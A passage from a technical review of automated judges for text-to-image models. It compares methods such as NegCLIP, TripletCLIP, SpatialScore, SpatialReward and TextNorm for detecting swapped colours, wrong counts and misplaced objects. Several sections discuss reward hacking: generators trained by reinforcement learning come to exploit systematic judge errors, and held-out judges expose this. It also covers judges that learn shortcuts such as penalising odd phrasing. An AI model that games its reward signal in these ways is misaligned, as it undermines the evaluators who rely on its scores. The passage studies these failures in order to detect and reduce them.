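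GPT-5.6 Sol, serving as the reference, reviewed 1,000 decisions that EPIC's checks made about single parts of a prompt. When a check passed an attribute, it was right 98.5% of the time, but the checks recognised only 51.0% of the attributes that were correct. Even so, EPIC raised the Soft-TIFA score for whole prompts from 34.2 to 71.5, using at most 32 generated or edited images per prompt, while best-of-32 with a multimodal judge reached 41.6. When Mun and colleagues had a multimodal model run EPIC's checks instead of separate tools such as an object detector, the score fell to 63.7.

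Most of EPIC's gain came from counting, where the score rose from 57.6 to 85.0. Attributes rose only from 88.9 to 92.2. On DrawBench, which has more natural prompts, people preferred EPIC's images to single unselected images for match with the prompt 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference was not statistically significant. DrawBench's prompts are also harder to break up. According to GPT-5.6 Sol, EPIC's list of checks covered everything in 97.6% of GenEval 2's prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench's.

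Some single parts are hard to check too, but a judge can break them down further. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) introduces a benchmark with prompts such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Its program draws a box around each die, has a multimodal model confirm that the boxes are right, records each number and adds them up in ordinary code, rather than asking the model for the total. On 117 hard questions, this raised agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%.

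Better generators may even make checking easier. Hu and colleagues' program sets a task aside when it can't locate the objects it needs. Across 25 systems, those with higher scores had fewer tasks set aside (rank correlation −0.92). Better generators could be drawing clearer objects. But wrong images may also lack the needed objects altogether, so the correlation doesn't prove that correct images from better generators are easier to judge.

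### Strong learners with weak teachers

Even if a judge is worse than the generator at recognising binding, training on its scores might still help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) found that a language model trained on labels from a less capable model could outperform its teacher. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes such results to the stronger model's better internal representations. If the stronger model already represents the right distinction, imperfect labels may be enough to make it use that distinction.

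Models trained by weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct labels, according to *Trust Functions* (2026). *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the teacher must generalise well and have accurate confidence, and that training should stop before the student fits the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had already warned that a strong model may copy errors that are easy to learn, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports the same limitation in its own method.

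None of these studies trained an image generator against a judge, but they suggest checking whether the generator represents binding better than its judge and whether the judge's errors are random or systematic.

### What the generator already represents

Researchers can test how well a diffusion model handles binding by using it as a classifier. They add noise to an image and have the model predict that noise with each candidate caption in turn. They take the caption with the smallest prediction error as the model's classification.

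*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) applied this method to Stable Diffusion, which beat two CLIP models at choosing captions on Winoground. One of these CLIP models uses the same text encoder as the Stable Diffusion version tested, so the paper attributes the improvement to how Stable Diffusion connects the words to the image. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023), CLIP and Stable Diffusion both recognised simple shapes 91% of the time. CLIP did no better than chance at matching shapes with colours, while Stable Diffusion had some success at this but failed on tasks that involved positions.

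A generator can represent colour binding better than a contrastive judge does. This may partly explain why training on CLIP's scores raised Show-o's results for two-colour prompts. Generators do not have this advantage over every judge. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) found that ViLT, a model that processes image and text together, did better than a classifier built from Stable Diffusion on both two-object tasks. Newer question-answering judges may also do better than the generators they supervise.

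The original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rarely placed objects where the prompt asked, but training on GenEval's rules taught it to do so. GenEval checks position by comparing the centres of two bounding boxes, which is simple and mostly reliable. The generator therefore seems to have learned from a judge that can't draw but is better than it at this one narrow task.

### Random and systematic errors

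Suppose a judge passes every correct image and also passes 20% of images with swapped colours. If those false passes are random, correct images still get a higher average reward for every prompt. The errors reduce the difference in reward between correct and swapped images, which slows training, but training still favours correct images.

Now suppose the false passes all come from the same 20 out of 100 prompts. These prompts ask for unusual combinations, such as a blue banana beside a yellow cup, and the judge passes every image in which the colours are swapped. If each prompt has the same number of swapped images, the overall rate of false passes is again 20%. But correct and swapped images for these 20 prompts get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the correct ones. If the judge also fails blue bananas because it doesn't recognise them, training will teach the generator to swap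 the colours.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes a similar point mathematically. In its model, simply training on biased weak labels does not lead to the right answer, however many there are.

Several errors described so far are systematic. For example, question-answering models tend to report four legs on a five-legged dog. Asking about one part at a time doesn't remove such errors, because a model that reports four legs on every dog will do so even when that is the only question. Relative scores, which Mask-GRPO uses, don't help either if the judge ranks the wrong image higher.

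Systematic errors are also more dangerous in search than in ordinary weak supervision. A student trained on a fixed set of labels encounters the teacher's mistakes only as often as they occur in that set, but in reinforcement learning, mistakes that raise the score become more common as training continues. Wang and colleagues add that updating the judge along with the model it supervises may not solve the problem, because both can develop the same blind spots.

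## Training judges on near-miss captions

CLIP's training batches rarely contain two captions that differ only in which colour goes with which object. An obvious fix is to write such captions and add them to the batches. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this to make NegCLIP, and many later attempts to improve binding in contrastive models use the same method.

### How NegCLIP works

NegCLIP is the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP after further training on COCO's photographs and captions. The program builds and uses each batch as follows:

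1. Take a set of images with their captions.
2. For each image, find the three images with the most similar CLIP vectors, and add one of them to the batch with its caption.
3. Make a hard negative from every caption by swapping two nouns, noun phrases, adjectives, adverbs or verb phrases. For example, a horse that eats grass while a zebra drinks water becomes a zebra that eats grass while a horse drinks water.
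4. Compute the similarity of every image to every caption, including the swapped ones.
5. Adjust the weights so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with any other, and each true caption scores higher with its own image than with any other.

For an image I, its caption C and the swapped caption C⁻, the loss is

−log( exp(s(I, C)/τ) / (exp(s(I, C)/τ) + exp(s(I, C⁻)/τ)) ).

If the denominator includes only the true and swapped captions and the temperature τ is 0.01, the loss is 0.69 when the two captions tie, 0.13 when the true caption scores 0.02 higher, and 2.13 when the swapped caption scores 0.02 higher. In a full batch, the denominator also includes all the other captions. Ordinary training rarely compares a true caption with a swapped version of it, but this training does so for every image.

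The swapped captions have no matching images, so the loss uses them only as wrong captions for an image, never to compare two images. The similar images from step 2 do train the model to choose between images, but they rarely differ only in binding.

NegCLIP scored 71% on ARO's attribute swaps, compared with 62% for CLIP. It also scored higher than CLIP on relations (81% against 63%) and on finding the original among shuffled captions (86% against 46% for COCO, and 91% against 59% for Flickr30k). Its image classification and retrieval were barely worse. Accuracy improved least on attribute swaps and most on rejecting shuffled text, which a model can often do without the image.

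### Fluent wrong captions

Hsieh and colleagues measured the gains again on SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions are as fluent and plausible as the right ones. They compared these results with accuracy on captions that simple rules had altered, as in ARO and CREPE. They also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO without any hard negatives, to separate the effect of the swapped captions from that of extra training. These are the results for swaps, in percent:

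| | Swaps made by rules | Fluent swaps (SugarCrepe) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 71.58 | 63.27 |
| CLIP fine-tuned without hard negatives | 68.81 | 70.83 |
| CLIP fine-tuned with swapped captions | 94.48 | 76.21 |
| People | 100 | 99.50 |

Training on swapped captions added 26 points over plain fine-tuning on the rule-made test, but only 5 on SugarCrepe. More than half of the total improvement on SugarCrepe came from plain fine-tuning on COCO, which is also the source of SugarCrepe's images.

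A version trained on negated captions scored 99.54% on rule-made negations, slightly above people, but did no better on swaps than after plain fine-tuning. A model can score well on the negation test by rejecting any caption that contains "no" or "not", because the wrong caption is usually the one with those words. Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe for this reason.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

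A model that understands a caption should also accept a different wording of it. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* with hard positives, which are small edits that leave the meaning intact. For "the crouched cat and the open door", ARO's wrong caption is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat". They made 28,748 hard positives by swapping phrases like this and another 27,443 by replacing a word or phrase, such as changing "next to" to "near".

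The model scores one image against the original caption, the hard positive and the wrong caption. In the table, "original" is how often the original beats the wrong caption, and "both" is how often both correct captions beat it. "Split" is how often the wrong caption scores between the two correct ones, which means the model treats two captions with the same meaning differently. Random scores would give 50%, 33.3% and 33.3%, respectively.

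| | Swaps: original | Swaps: both | Swaps: split | Replacements: original | Replacements: both | Replacements: split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| NegCLIP | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 |
| DAC-LLM | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 97 | 0 |

DAC-LLM is another version of CLIP, trained on captions from a language model and on hard negatives with replaced words. Its 26-point lead over CLIP on replacements shrinks to 2 points once the hard positive also has to beat the wrong caption. For one picture of brown grass, it gave "brown grass" a score of 0.152, the wrong caption "blue grass" 0.143, and the hard positive "chestnut grass" 0.134.

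Kamath and colleagues explain this by the training data. Every edited caption in hard-negative training is wrong, so a model can lower its loss by detecting edits and giving them low scores, without checking the image. Suppose a judge computes

score = evidence for the words in the image − 0.03 if the caption looks edited.

An image of a crouched cat and an open door contains every object and attribute named in both the correct caption and "the open cat and the crouched door". A judge can still pick the correct caption without checking which attribute belongs to which object, because "crouched door" is an odd phrase. In best-of-N search, the judge scores all candidate images against the same prompt, so a penalty for odd phrasing applies to all of them or none and doesn't change which image it selects. A judge could therefore gain ten points on ARO and be no better for search.

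The evidence that this happens is stronger for replacements than for swaps. Requiring a second correct caption to beat the wrong one can only lower a model's score, and on swaps it lowers CLIP's by 10.9 points. NegCLIP loses 14.2 points, but its lead over CLIP only shrinks from 10 points to 7, so it doesn't seem to have learned only to detect edits. Kamath and colleagues also argue that oversensitivity transfers from one kind of edit to another. But when the edit was a replacement, the models trained on swaps scored the wrong caption between the two correct ones slightly less often than CLIP did.

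They then trained CLIP on 591,753 COCO captions, each paired with one hard positive and one hard negative. On replacements, both correct captions outscored the incorrect one 58.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% after training on hard negatives alone. On swaps, the figures were 61.1% and 60.5%. The model still performed well on standard tests. Its scores also stayed close to CLIP's, which matters for a judge with a fixed pass threshold. For the original captions in the replacement test, CLIP's average score was 0.234 and this model's was 0.232, while DAC-LLM's had fallen to 0.160.

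### Drawing the edited caption

Another way to block the shortcut is to provide an image for which the edited caption is right. Patel, Kusumba and colleagues (2024), in *TripletCLIP*, had a language model rewrite captions so that they no longer fitted their images, and had the fast image generator SDXL-Turbo draw the new captions. This gave them 13 million additional pairs. If I and C are the original image and caption, and I′ and C′ the new ones, then

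loss = NegCLIP loss for I and C, with C′ as the hard negative + NegCLIP loss for I′ and C′, with C as the hard negative.

C′ is now wrong for I and right for I′, so giving it low scores everywhere no longer helps.

Patel and colleagues trained small models from scratch to compare the ingredients, with these results in percent:

| Hard negatives in training | SugarCrepe | Retrieval | Classification (ImageNet) |
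| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.09 | 8.19 | 3.79 |
| Images only | 56.28 | 9.20 | 4.48 |
| Captions only | 61.69 | 8.36 | 3.84 |
| Both (TripletCLIP) | 63.49 | 16.42 | 7.31 |

Adding the generated images nearly doubled the scores on ordinary tasks but raised the SugarCrepe score by less than two points over using the captions alone. All these models are weak in absolute terms, since OpenAI's ordinary CLIP gets about 73% on SugarCrepe. It also isn't clear how accurate the labels are for binding. If the caption asks for a blue cube and a red sphere but SDXL-Turbo draws a red cube and a blue sphere, the judge learns from a mismatched pair.

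TripletCLIP's loss leaves another gap that matters for search. It rewards the model for scoring C above C′ on I, and C′ above C on I′, which is what Winoground's text score measures. It doesn't directly compare I with I′ for the same caption, so a sharper I′ could still outscore I for both captions. The "images only" version makes that comparison, and its small gain may understate its value because SugarCrepe tests only the choice between captions. When Patel and colleagues tested existing models on their new pairs, CLIP (ViT-B/32) got a text score of 68% and an image score of 40%.

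### Matching words to parts of the image

Pushing apart the vectors of two nearly identical captions can also damage what CLIP already does well. Oh, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality*, tried to limit this damage with FSC-CLIP. Its loss still compares whole captions with whole images, but adds a finer comparison. For each token, it averages the vectors of the image patches, giving more weight to patches that resemble the token, and compares the token with this average. It then adds up the results over the caption. This local score is also computed for the hard negatives. FSC-CLIP puts less weight on hard negatives that the model already rejects confidently, and it treats every hard negative as very slightly correct instead of entirely wrong.

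Oh and colleagues compared several models after fine-tuning on COCO. CE-CLIP is another method that uses hard negatives.

| | Average of 11 composition tests | Winoground | Classification | Finding the caption | Finding the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 46.1 | 8.8 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 45.8 |
| NegCLIP | 52.4 | 8.0 | 55.9 | 66.8 | 58.4 |
| CE-CLIP | 52.0 | 5.2 | 49.9 | 59.2 | 57.4 |
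| FSC-CLIP | 54.2 | 9.5 | 55.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |

The training that produces CE-CLIP's gain also lowers its classification accuracy by seven points, while NegCLIP and FSC-CLIP lose little more than one. Oh and colleagues point out that COCO overlaps with the retrieval tests, which may partly explain the better retrieval scores. On Winoground, where a model also has to choose between images, all four models score below chance. The other tests show that training on near-miss captions helps models choose between captions, but the Winoground results don't show that it helps them choose between images.

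### Near-miss images for the same prompt

*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images with a judge called SpatialScore. GPT-5 wrote prompts with several spatial relations, then changed one or more of them. A prompt might put a frying pan on the left burner and a kettle on the right, and the changed version would swap them. One image generator drew both versions, so the judge couldn't use differences in style between generators to pick the right image. People discarded a pair if the first image violated the original prompt or the second showed the same layout, which left more than 80,000 pairs.

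Tang and colleagues built SpatialScore by fine-tuning the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to score both images against the original prompt and rank the correct one higher, using the same kind of loss as ImageReward. Best-of-N and GRPO require this kind of comparison. On 365 further pairs, SpatialScore chose the correct image 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89.0% for GPT-5, 65.2% for HPSv3 and 60.3% for VQAScore. PickScore and ImageReward were near 50%. SpatialScore led Gemini by only about three pairs, and it had the advantage of training on pairs made in the same way.

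Judges could learn a shortcut here too, because the correct image always comes from GPT-5's original prompt and the wrong one from an edited prompt. If the edited layouts look less natural, a judge can learn to prefer natural layouts. Using each image as the correct one for its own prompt and the wrong one for the other, as TripletCLIP does, would remove this shortcut.

They then used SpatialScore as the reward for training FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO's method. For comparison, they tested a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on GenEval's rules. Other judges scored the results on long prompts:

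| | Original | Trained on GenEval | Trained on SpatialScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpatialScore (the reward itself) | 2.18 | 3.01 | 7.81 |
| Basic relations in TIIF-Bench, judged by GPT-4o | 75.8% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Flat layouts in UniGenBench++, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.9% | 44.5% | 89.1% |
| Layouts with depth in UniGenBench++, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 40.5% | 80.1% |

Training on GenEval's short prompts made performance on long prompts much worse, whereas training on SpatialScore improved it. Under GenEval's own rules, the pass rate for positions rose from 19% to 37%, which confirms part of the gain. The pass rate for correct colours on two objects rose from 45% to 66%, although the reward was mainly about layout. By the same rough estimate as for Show-o, drawing both objects more often would alone have raised this rate to only about 51%, so binding or colour probably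 improved as well.

The reward, SpatialScore, also seems to overrate the generator trained on it. It scores the trained FLUX.1-dev clearly above Qwen-Image, which was not trained on the reward, by 7.81 to 6.74. But Qwen-Image does better on 7 of the 11 spatial measures from other benchmarks. Tang and colleagues had people check the judge's training pairs and used held-out judges to confirm the gains from using it, but they report no human ratings of the trained generator's images.

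### Checking a list of constraints

*SpatialReward*, despite the similar name, works quite differently. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialReward*, fine-tuned a multimodal model to turn a prompt into a list of things the image must contain and things it must not. Detectors then check each object's presence, number, colour, orientation and depth, and a text reader checks any writing. The reward for a count is

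exp(−|number detected − number requested|),

so a fifth wolf in a picture of four wolves cuts it from 1 to 0.37. For relations such as "on" or "inside", Qwen2.5-VL receives the boxes and the results of the earlier checks and reasons step by step to a score. The total subtracts points for anything the image shouldn't contain.

Zhou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards with the same prompts and settings. SpatRelBench is their own benchmark of harder spatial prompts, and UnifiedReward is a multimodal judge trained by other researchers.

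| Reward | GenEval, all tasks | GenEval, two colours | GenEval, position | SpatRelBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 67% | 58% | 28% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 61% | 55% | 24% | 26% |
| ImageReward | 80% | 77% | 70% | 30% |
| UnifiedReward | 89% | 78% | 81% | 33% |
| SpatialReward | 95% | 91% | 98% | 42% |

Using Qwen2.5-VL directly as the reward lowered the GenEval score, so the detector checks matter. When Zhou and colleagues removed them from SpatialReward, its GenEval result fell from 95% to 70%. More surprisingly, training on ImageReward greatly improved object positions on GenEval, even though ImageReward was no better than guessing on Tang and colleagues' near-miss pairs. The two tests use very different prompts, but a judge's failure on clean near misses evidently isn't enough to predict what a generator will learn from it.

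Both benchmarks favour SpatialReward to some extent because they also rely on detectors and similar specialised models. SpatialReward checks colours in the same way as GenEval. Changes were small on measures less closely related to the reward. PickScore rose from 22.34 to 22.52, and predicted visual appeal fell from 5.39 to 5.23.

Zhou and colleagues compared SpatialReward's verdicts with people's on 500 ordinary images from GPT-4o. SpatialReward agreed with people on spatial relations 79% of the time, compared with 68% for CLIPScore and 72% for UnifiedReward. The study doesn't show whether people would find the trained generators' images as accurate as the detectors' scores suggest.

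### Searching against a repaired CLIP

The results for NegCLIP, TripletCLIP and FSC-CLIP all come from fixed images and captions. None of these studies optimises images against a CLIP model trained on hard negatives and counts how many have the wrong binding.

Such an experiment would need four judges built on the same CLIP network: the original, one fine-tuned without hard negatives, NegCLIP, and one trained on both hard negatives and hard positives. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium could generate 64 images for each of 200 prompts that give two objects different colours. Half of the prompts should describe usual combinations and half unusual ones, such as a blue banana beside a yellow cup. People who don't know which image each judge scored highest would record whether both objects are present and what colour each one is.

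With every image labelled, the researchers could calculate the best-of-N result for any N up to 64 and check whether a correct candidate was available. They should measure the share of selected images with swapped colours among only those that show both objects, so that a fall in missing objects isn't mistaken for better binding. If NegCLIP has mostly learned to detect edited captions, this share should be about the same as with the judge fine-tuned without hard negatives. If NegCLIP has learned to bind colours to objects, the share should fall as N grows. If the share fell and then rose, that would mean some swapped images get NegCLIP's highest scores.

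The next test should use gradients from the same judges to steer image generation, and people would have to label the resulting images separately. A judge that keeps its advantage in best-of-64 sampling could still lose it here, because gradient steering can produce images that sampling almost never would.

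## Several judges, unseen judges and limits on optimization

Besides retraining a judge, developers can guard against its errors by requiring approval from a second judge, checking the results with a judge that took no part in the search, computing the scores differently, or limiting how far training moves the generator. Each method addresses a different failure. Few of the published tests measure swapped attributes directly.

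### When a second judge helps

Suppose two judges each pass 30% of wrong images and 90% of correct ones, and an image has to pass both. As in the earlier examples, 30% of the generator's images are correct:

| | Wrong images that pass | Correct images that pass | Share correct among passed images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 30% | 90% | 56% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 9% | 81% | 79% |
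| Two judges, identical errors | 30% | 90% | 56% |

The second judge changes nothing if it makes the same errors as the first. If its errors are independent, it stops 70% of the first judge's false passes but also rejects some additional correct images.

Real judges probably fall in between. Suppose 20% of wrong images look right to every judge, perhaps because all the judges were trained on web data in which bananas are yellow, and each judge independently passes 12.5% of the other wrong images. Each judge alone still passes 30% of wrong images (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). Two judges together pass 21%, and adding more cannot bring this below 20%. About 94% of the wrong images that pass both judges are ones that look right to every judge. Iyengar's judges of mathematics answers shared many errors of this kind.

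### Averaging scores and rewards

Averaging is more lenient than requiring two approvals, because a high score from one judge can offset a low score from another. Ma and colleagues averaged ranks, since CLIPScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score use different scales. Their program sorts the candidate images by each judge's score and keeps the image with the best average rank.

Combining judges in an ensemble works well against opposing biases. On DrawBench, selecting for appeal alone lowered the average CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69, and selecting for CLIPScore alone lowered the appeal score from 5.79 to 5.68. The ensemble raised CLIPScore to 0.77 and the appeal score to 6.06. Gemini, which was not used for selection, gave the ensemble's images 88.2 out of 100, compared with 87.1 for images selected with ImageReward alone.

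On the compositional prompts of T2I-CompBench, however, ImageReward alone did better in every category:

| Selecting judge | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Counting | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |

Ma and colleagues blame Aesthetic Score, which never receives the prompt. Suppose an image with the right colours ranks 1st on ImageReward, 5th on CLIPScore and 40th on Aesthetic Score, while one with swapped colours ranks 9th, 6th and 2nd. Their average ranks are 15.3 and 5.7, so the ensemble picks the swapped image even though both judges that receive the prompt ranked the correct one higher. ImageReward may have led on colour, shape and texture partly because it and the evaluator are both built on BLIP, but it also led on spatial relations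 and counting, which a detector scores.

In reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues combined Human Preference Score with the object detector Grounding DINO, two rewards with different biases. They trained two sizes of Janus-Pro and had GPT-4o, which supplied none of the rewards, rate how consistent the images were with the prompts of the WISE benchmark:

| Reward | Janus-Pro, 1 billion parameters | Janus-Pro, 7 billion parameters |
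| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.242 | 0.434 |
| Human Preference Score | 0.296 | 0.416 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.445 |
| Both | 0.319 | 0.478 |

Training the larger model on Human Preference Score alone made its images less consistent with the prompts. Adding the detector made them more consistent than before training. But training still favoured Human Preference Score, so the images remained oversaturated, and they had the same bent and duplicated shapes as with either reward alone. Neither judge reliably penalises such flaws, so their average can't either.

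### A separate judge for visual flaws

Hong and colleagues therefore added a third judge, ArtifactReward, which has only one task. It asks the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and its score is

ArtifactReward = P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no")).

They left the model's weights unchanged and improved only the prompt. The first version was a simple question about unrealistic artifacts. A program collected images that the model misjudged, had a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the prompt, and kept the versions that worked best. This took about 200 labelled images. One resulting prompt tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

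On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 cases, the flawed image higher in 39, and tied in 2. Counting ties as half, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing judge. Accuracy may be somewhat lower on images unlike those used to tune the instruction.

Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward improved realism a lot and consistency with the prompt a little. These are GPT-4o's ratings for the smaller Janus-Pro:

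| Reward | Consistency without → with ArtifactReward | Realism without → with ArtifactReward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human Preference Score | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 |
| ORM | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 |
| Human Preference Score and Grounding DINO | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 |

ArtifactReward's question doesn't include the prompt. ArtifactReward can lower the score of an image of a man with a bear's head, but it gives full marks to a flawless picture of a blue cube and a red sphere whatever the prompt was. An ensemble can detect binding errors only if at least one of its judges can.

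### Judges kept out of the search

A held-out judge can reveal reward hacking, but it doesn't prevent it. If the training judge's score rises while the held-out judge's score falls, the generator has probably learned to exploit the training judge. If both scores rise, either the images improved or the two judges share an error.

Judges in the same family are likely to share errors because they start from the same weights or learned from the same data. For example, if fine-tuning on human choices didn't fix CLIP's weakness with swapped colours, a generator trained on Human Preference Score v2 can swap colours without lowering its PickScore. GLIDE's inflated CLIP scores similarly carried over from one CLIP model to another. Using a judge from a different family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since even the unrelated multimodal judges in Bhatnagar's experiment passed many of the same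 wrong images.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, used a second family systematically. They trained three generators with written corrections from Qwen3-VL-32B. GenEval 2's official scorer, Soft-TIFA, uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model from the same family. They therefore had InternVL3.5-38B answer exactly the same questions and combined its answers in the same way. The table gives the geometric means on 400 prompts that they didn't use in training:

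| Generator | Qwen3-VL-8B, before → after | InternVL3.5-38B, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 44.7 | 50.4 → 59.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 |

The gains are about the same size with both judges, and for two of the three generators they are larger with InternVL. If training had mainly exploited errors specific to Qwen models, the gains should have been clearly smaller with InternVL. Both judges answer the same questions, so differences between them can't come from the choice of questions. But the scores depend heavily on the judge. InternVL rates untrained Qwen-Image-2512 higher than Qwen3-VL rates the trained version.

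InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL both build on a Qwen3 language model, so the two families aren't fully independent. GenEval's detector is a more independent check, and its scores also rose after training, from 67.3% to 74.1% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 73.9% to 77.3% for Qwen-Image-2512.

Other work from 2026 varies in how far the reported score is from the optimized one:

| Experiment | What training or selection optimized | What evaluated the images |
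| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and Liu's study of Flow-GRPO | GenEval's rules | GenEval's rules, with exact counts |
| SpatialReward | Detectors and Qwen2.5-VL | GenEval and another benchmark with similar detectors |
| SpatialScore | A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GenEval |
| ArtifactReward | ArtifactReward with other judges | GPT-4o and a second benchmark's own judges |
| Bhatnagar's best-of-16 | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, a detector and people |

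The first two experiments give the weakest evidence of better images, because a generator that suits the detector will do well on both sides of the comparison. Only the last experiment's main comparison used human labels for the selected images.

Training and testing can share prompts as well as judges. Li and colleagues report that earlier work on UniEvo-VL, another method that learns from a model's critiques, trained on all 800 GenEval 2 prompts and then tested on the same 800. A generator could improve on such a test by learning those particular prompts. For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2512 on 800 newly generated prompts, none of them in GenEval 2. Its Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 still rose from 31.8 to 49.0.

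They also report that the share of correct attributes rose from 74.6% to 89.8% for this generator. This is the closest figure to a measure of binding, but it comes from a run that trained and tested on the same prompts, and it includes cases where no attributes could be mixed up.

### Scoring an image against contrasting prompts

TextNorm, from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, changes how a program uses an existing judge. It addresses the problem that some images score highly with almost any related caption. The judge scores the image with the real prompt x0 and also with contrasting prompts x1 to xm, which have similar wording but a different meaning. For an image y, the normalized score is

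exp(r(x0, y)/τ) / ( exp(r(x0, y)/τ) + Σ exp(r(xi, y)/τ) ),

where r is the judge's ordinary score, τ is a constant and the sum runs over the contrasting prompts. This function is called a softmax. Its value is close to 1 if the image fits the real prompt much better than the alternatives.

The cube example from the discussion of Winoground, where the judge preferred the swapped picture, shows what this can do for exchanged colours. With the swapped caption as the only contrasting prompt and τ = 0.01, the scores become:

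| | Real prompt | Swapped prompt | Normalized score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct image | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73 |
| Swapped image | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1 / (1 + e^1) = 0.27 |

Best-of-N would now keep the correct image. The swapped picture's general advantage raised its score for both captions, so it cancels out.

With one contrasting prompt, the normalized score depends only on the difference between an image's two scores. The correct image therefore wins whenever

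s(C0, I0) − s(C1, I0) > s(C0, I1) − s(C1, I1).

Rearranging the terms gives the condition for the matching score, which CLIP and SigLIP met for most ColorSwap items despite their low group scores. So if the program is given the swap to check for, normalization could make even a contrastive judge fairly good at choosing between two such images. Normalization can't help if the judge gives both captions the same score, because every image then gets 0.5.

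The contrasting prompts also have to include one that describes the error. Suppose both objects in the picture are red, and the judge gives it 0.28 with both the real prompt and the swapped one, so its normalized score is 0.50. If the list also includes "a red cube beside a red sphere" and the judge gives that caption 0.31, the normalized score falls to 0.05.

Kim and colleagues wrote the contrasting prompts by rule for simple cases, such as other numbers of the same object, and had a language model write them for more complex prompts. They gave it examples of errors that generators often make. They then tested TextNorm on 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 50 images per prompt and three annotators per image. These are the chances, in percent, that an image people accepted outscored one they rejected for the same prompt:

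| | Varied prompts | Counts | Pairs of objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 67.1 | 59.5 | 71.7 |
| ImageReward | 76.1 | 65.7 | 77.4 |
| PickScore | 74.7 | 73.1 | 78.5 |
| TextNorm | 78.8 | 80.7 | 84.4 |

TextNorm here combines normalized scores from ImageReward and PickScore. For varied prompts and counts, it also subtracts a penalty when the two disagree:

score = average − λ · variance.

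With λ = 1, an image with normalized scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets the mean minus the variance, 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51, so it would lose to an image with two scores of 0.58. The penalty lowers the rank of an image that exploits only one judge. If both judges overrate an image equally, the variance is zero and so is the penalty.

Much of TextNorm's improvement came from using two judges. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore alone reached 76.4%. Suitable contrasting prompts raised this to 78.0%, and combining it with ImageReward raised it to 82.2%. Random contrasting prompts lowered it to 64.1%, so the choice of prompts matters. Kim and colleagues tuned some of TextNorm's settings on this benchmark, which may favour it slightly.

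When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on images selected and weighted by TextNorm, people preferred the results for match with the prompt about twice as often as those from training on ImageReward or PickScore, and image quality was similar. With reinforcement learning, the match improved further but image quality got worse. They suspect this is because the annotators whose labels they used for tuning had looked mainly at the match with the prompt. Their object-pair prompts, such as "a cat and a dog", have no colours to exchange, so the calculation for the cube remains untested in search.

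Question lists allow a different correction, also used in DSG, which accounts for which questions depend on others. Li and colleagues applied it on OneIG-Bench, a benchmark with longer prompts. It removes false credit for missing objects but doesn't help with swapped colours, because both objects are present and the judge still has to answer the colour questions correctly.

### Limits on how far training moves the generator

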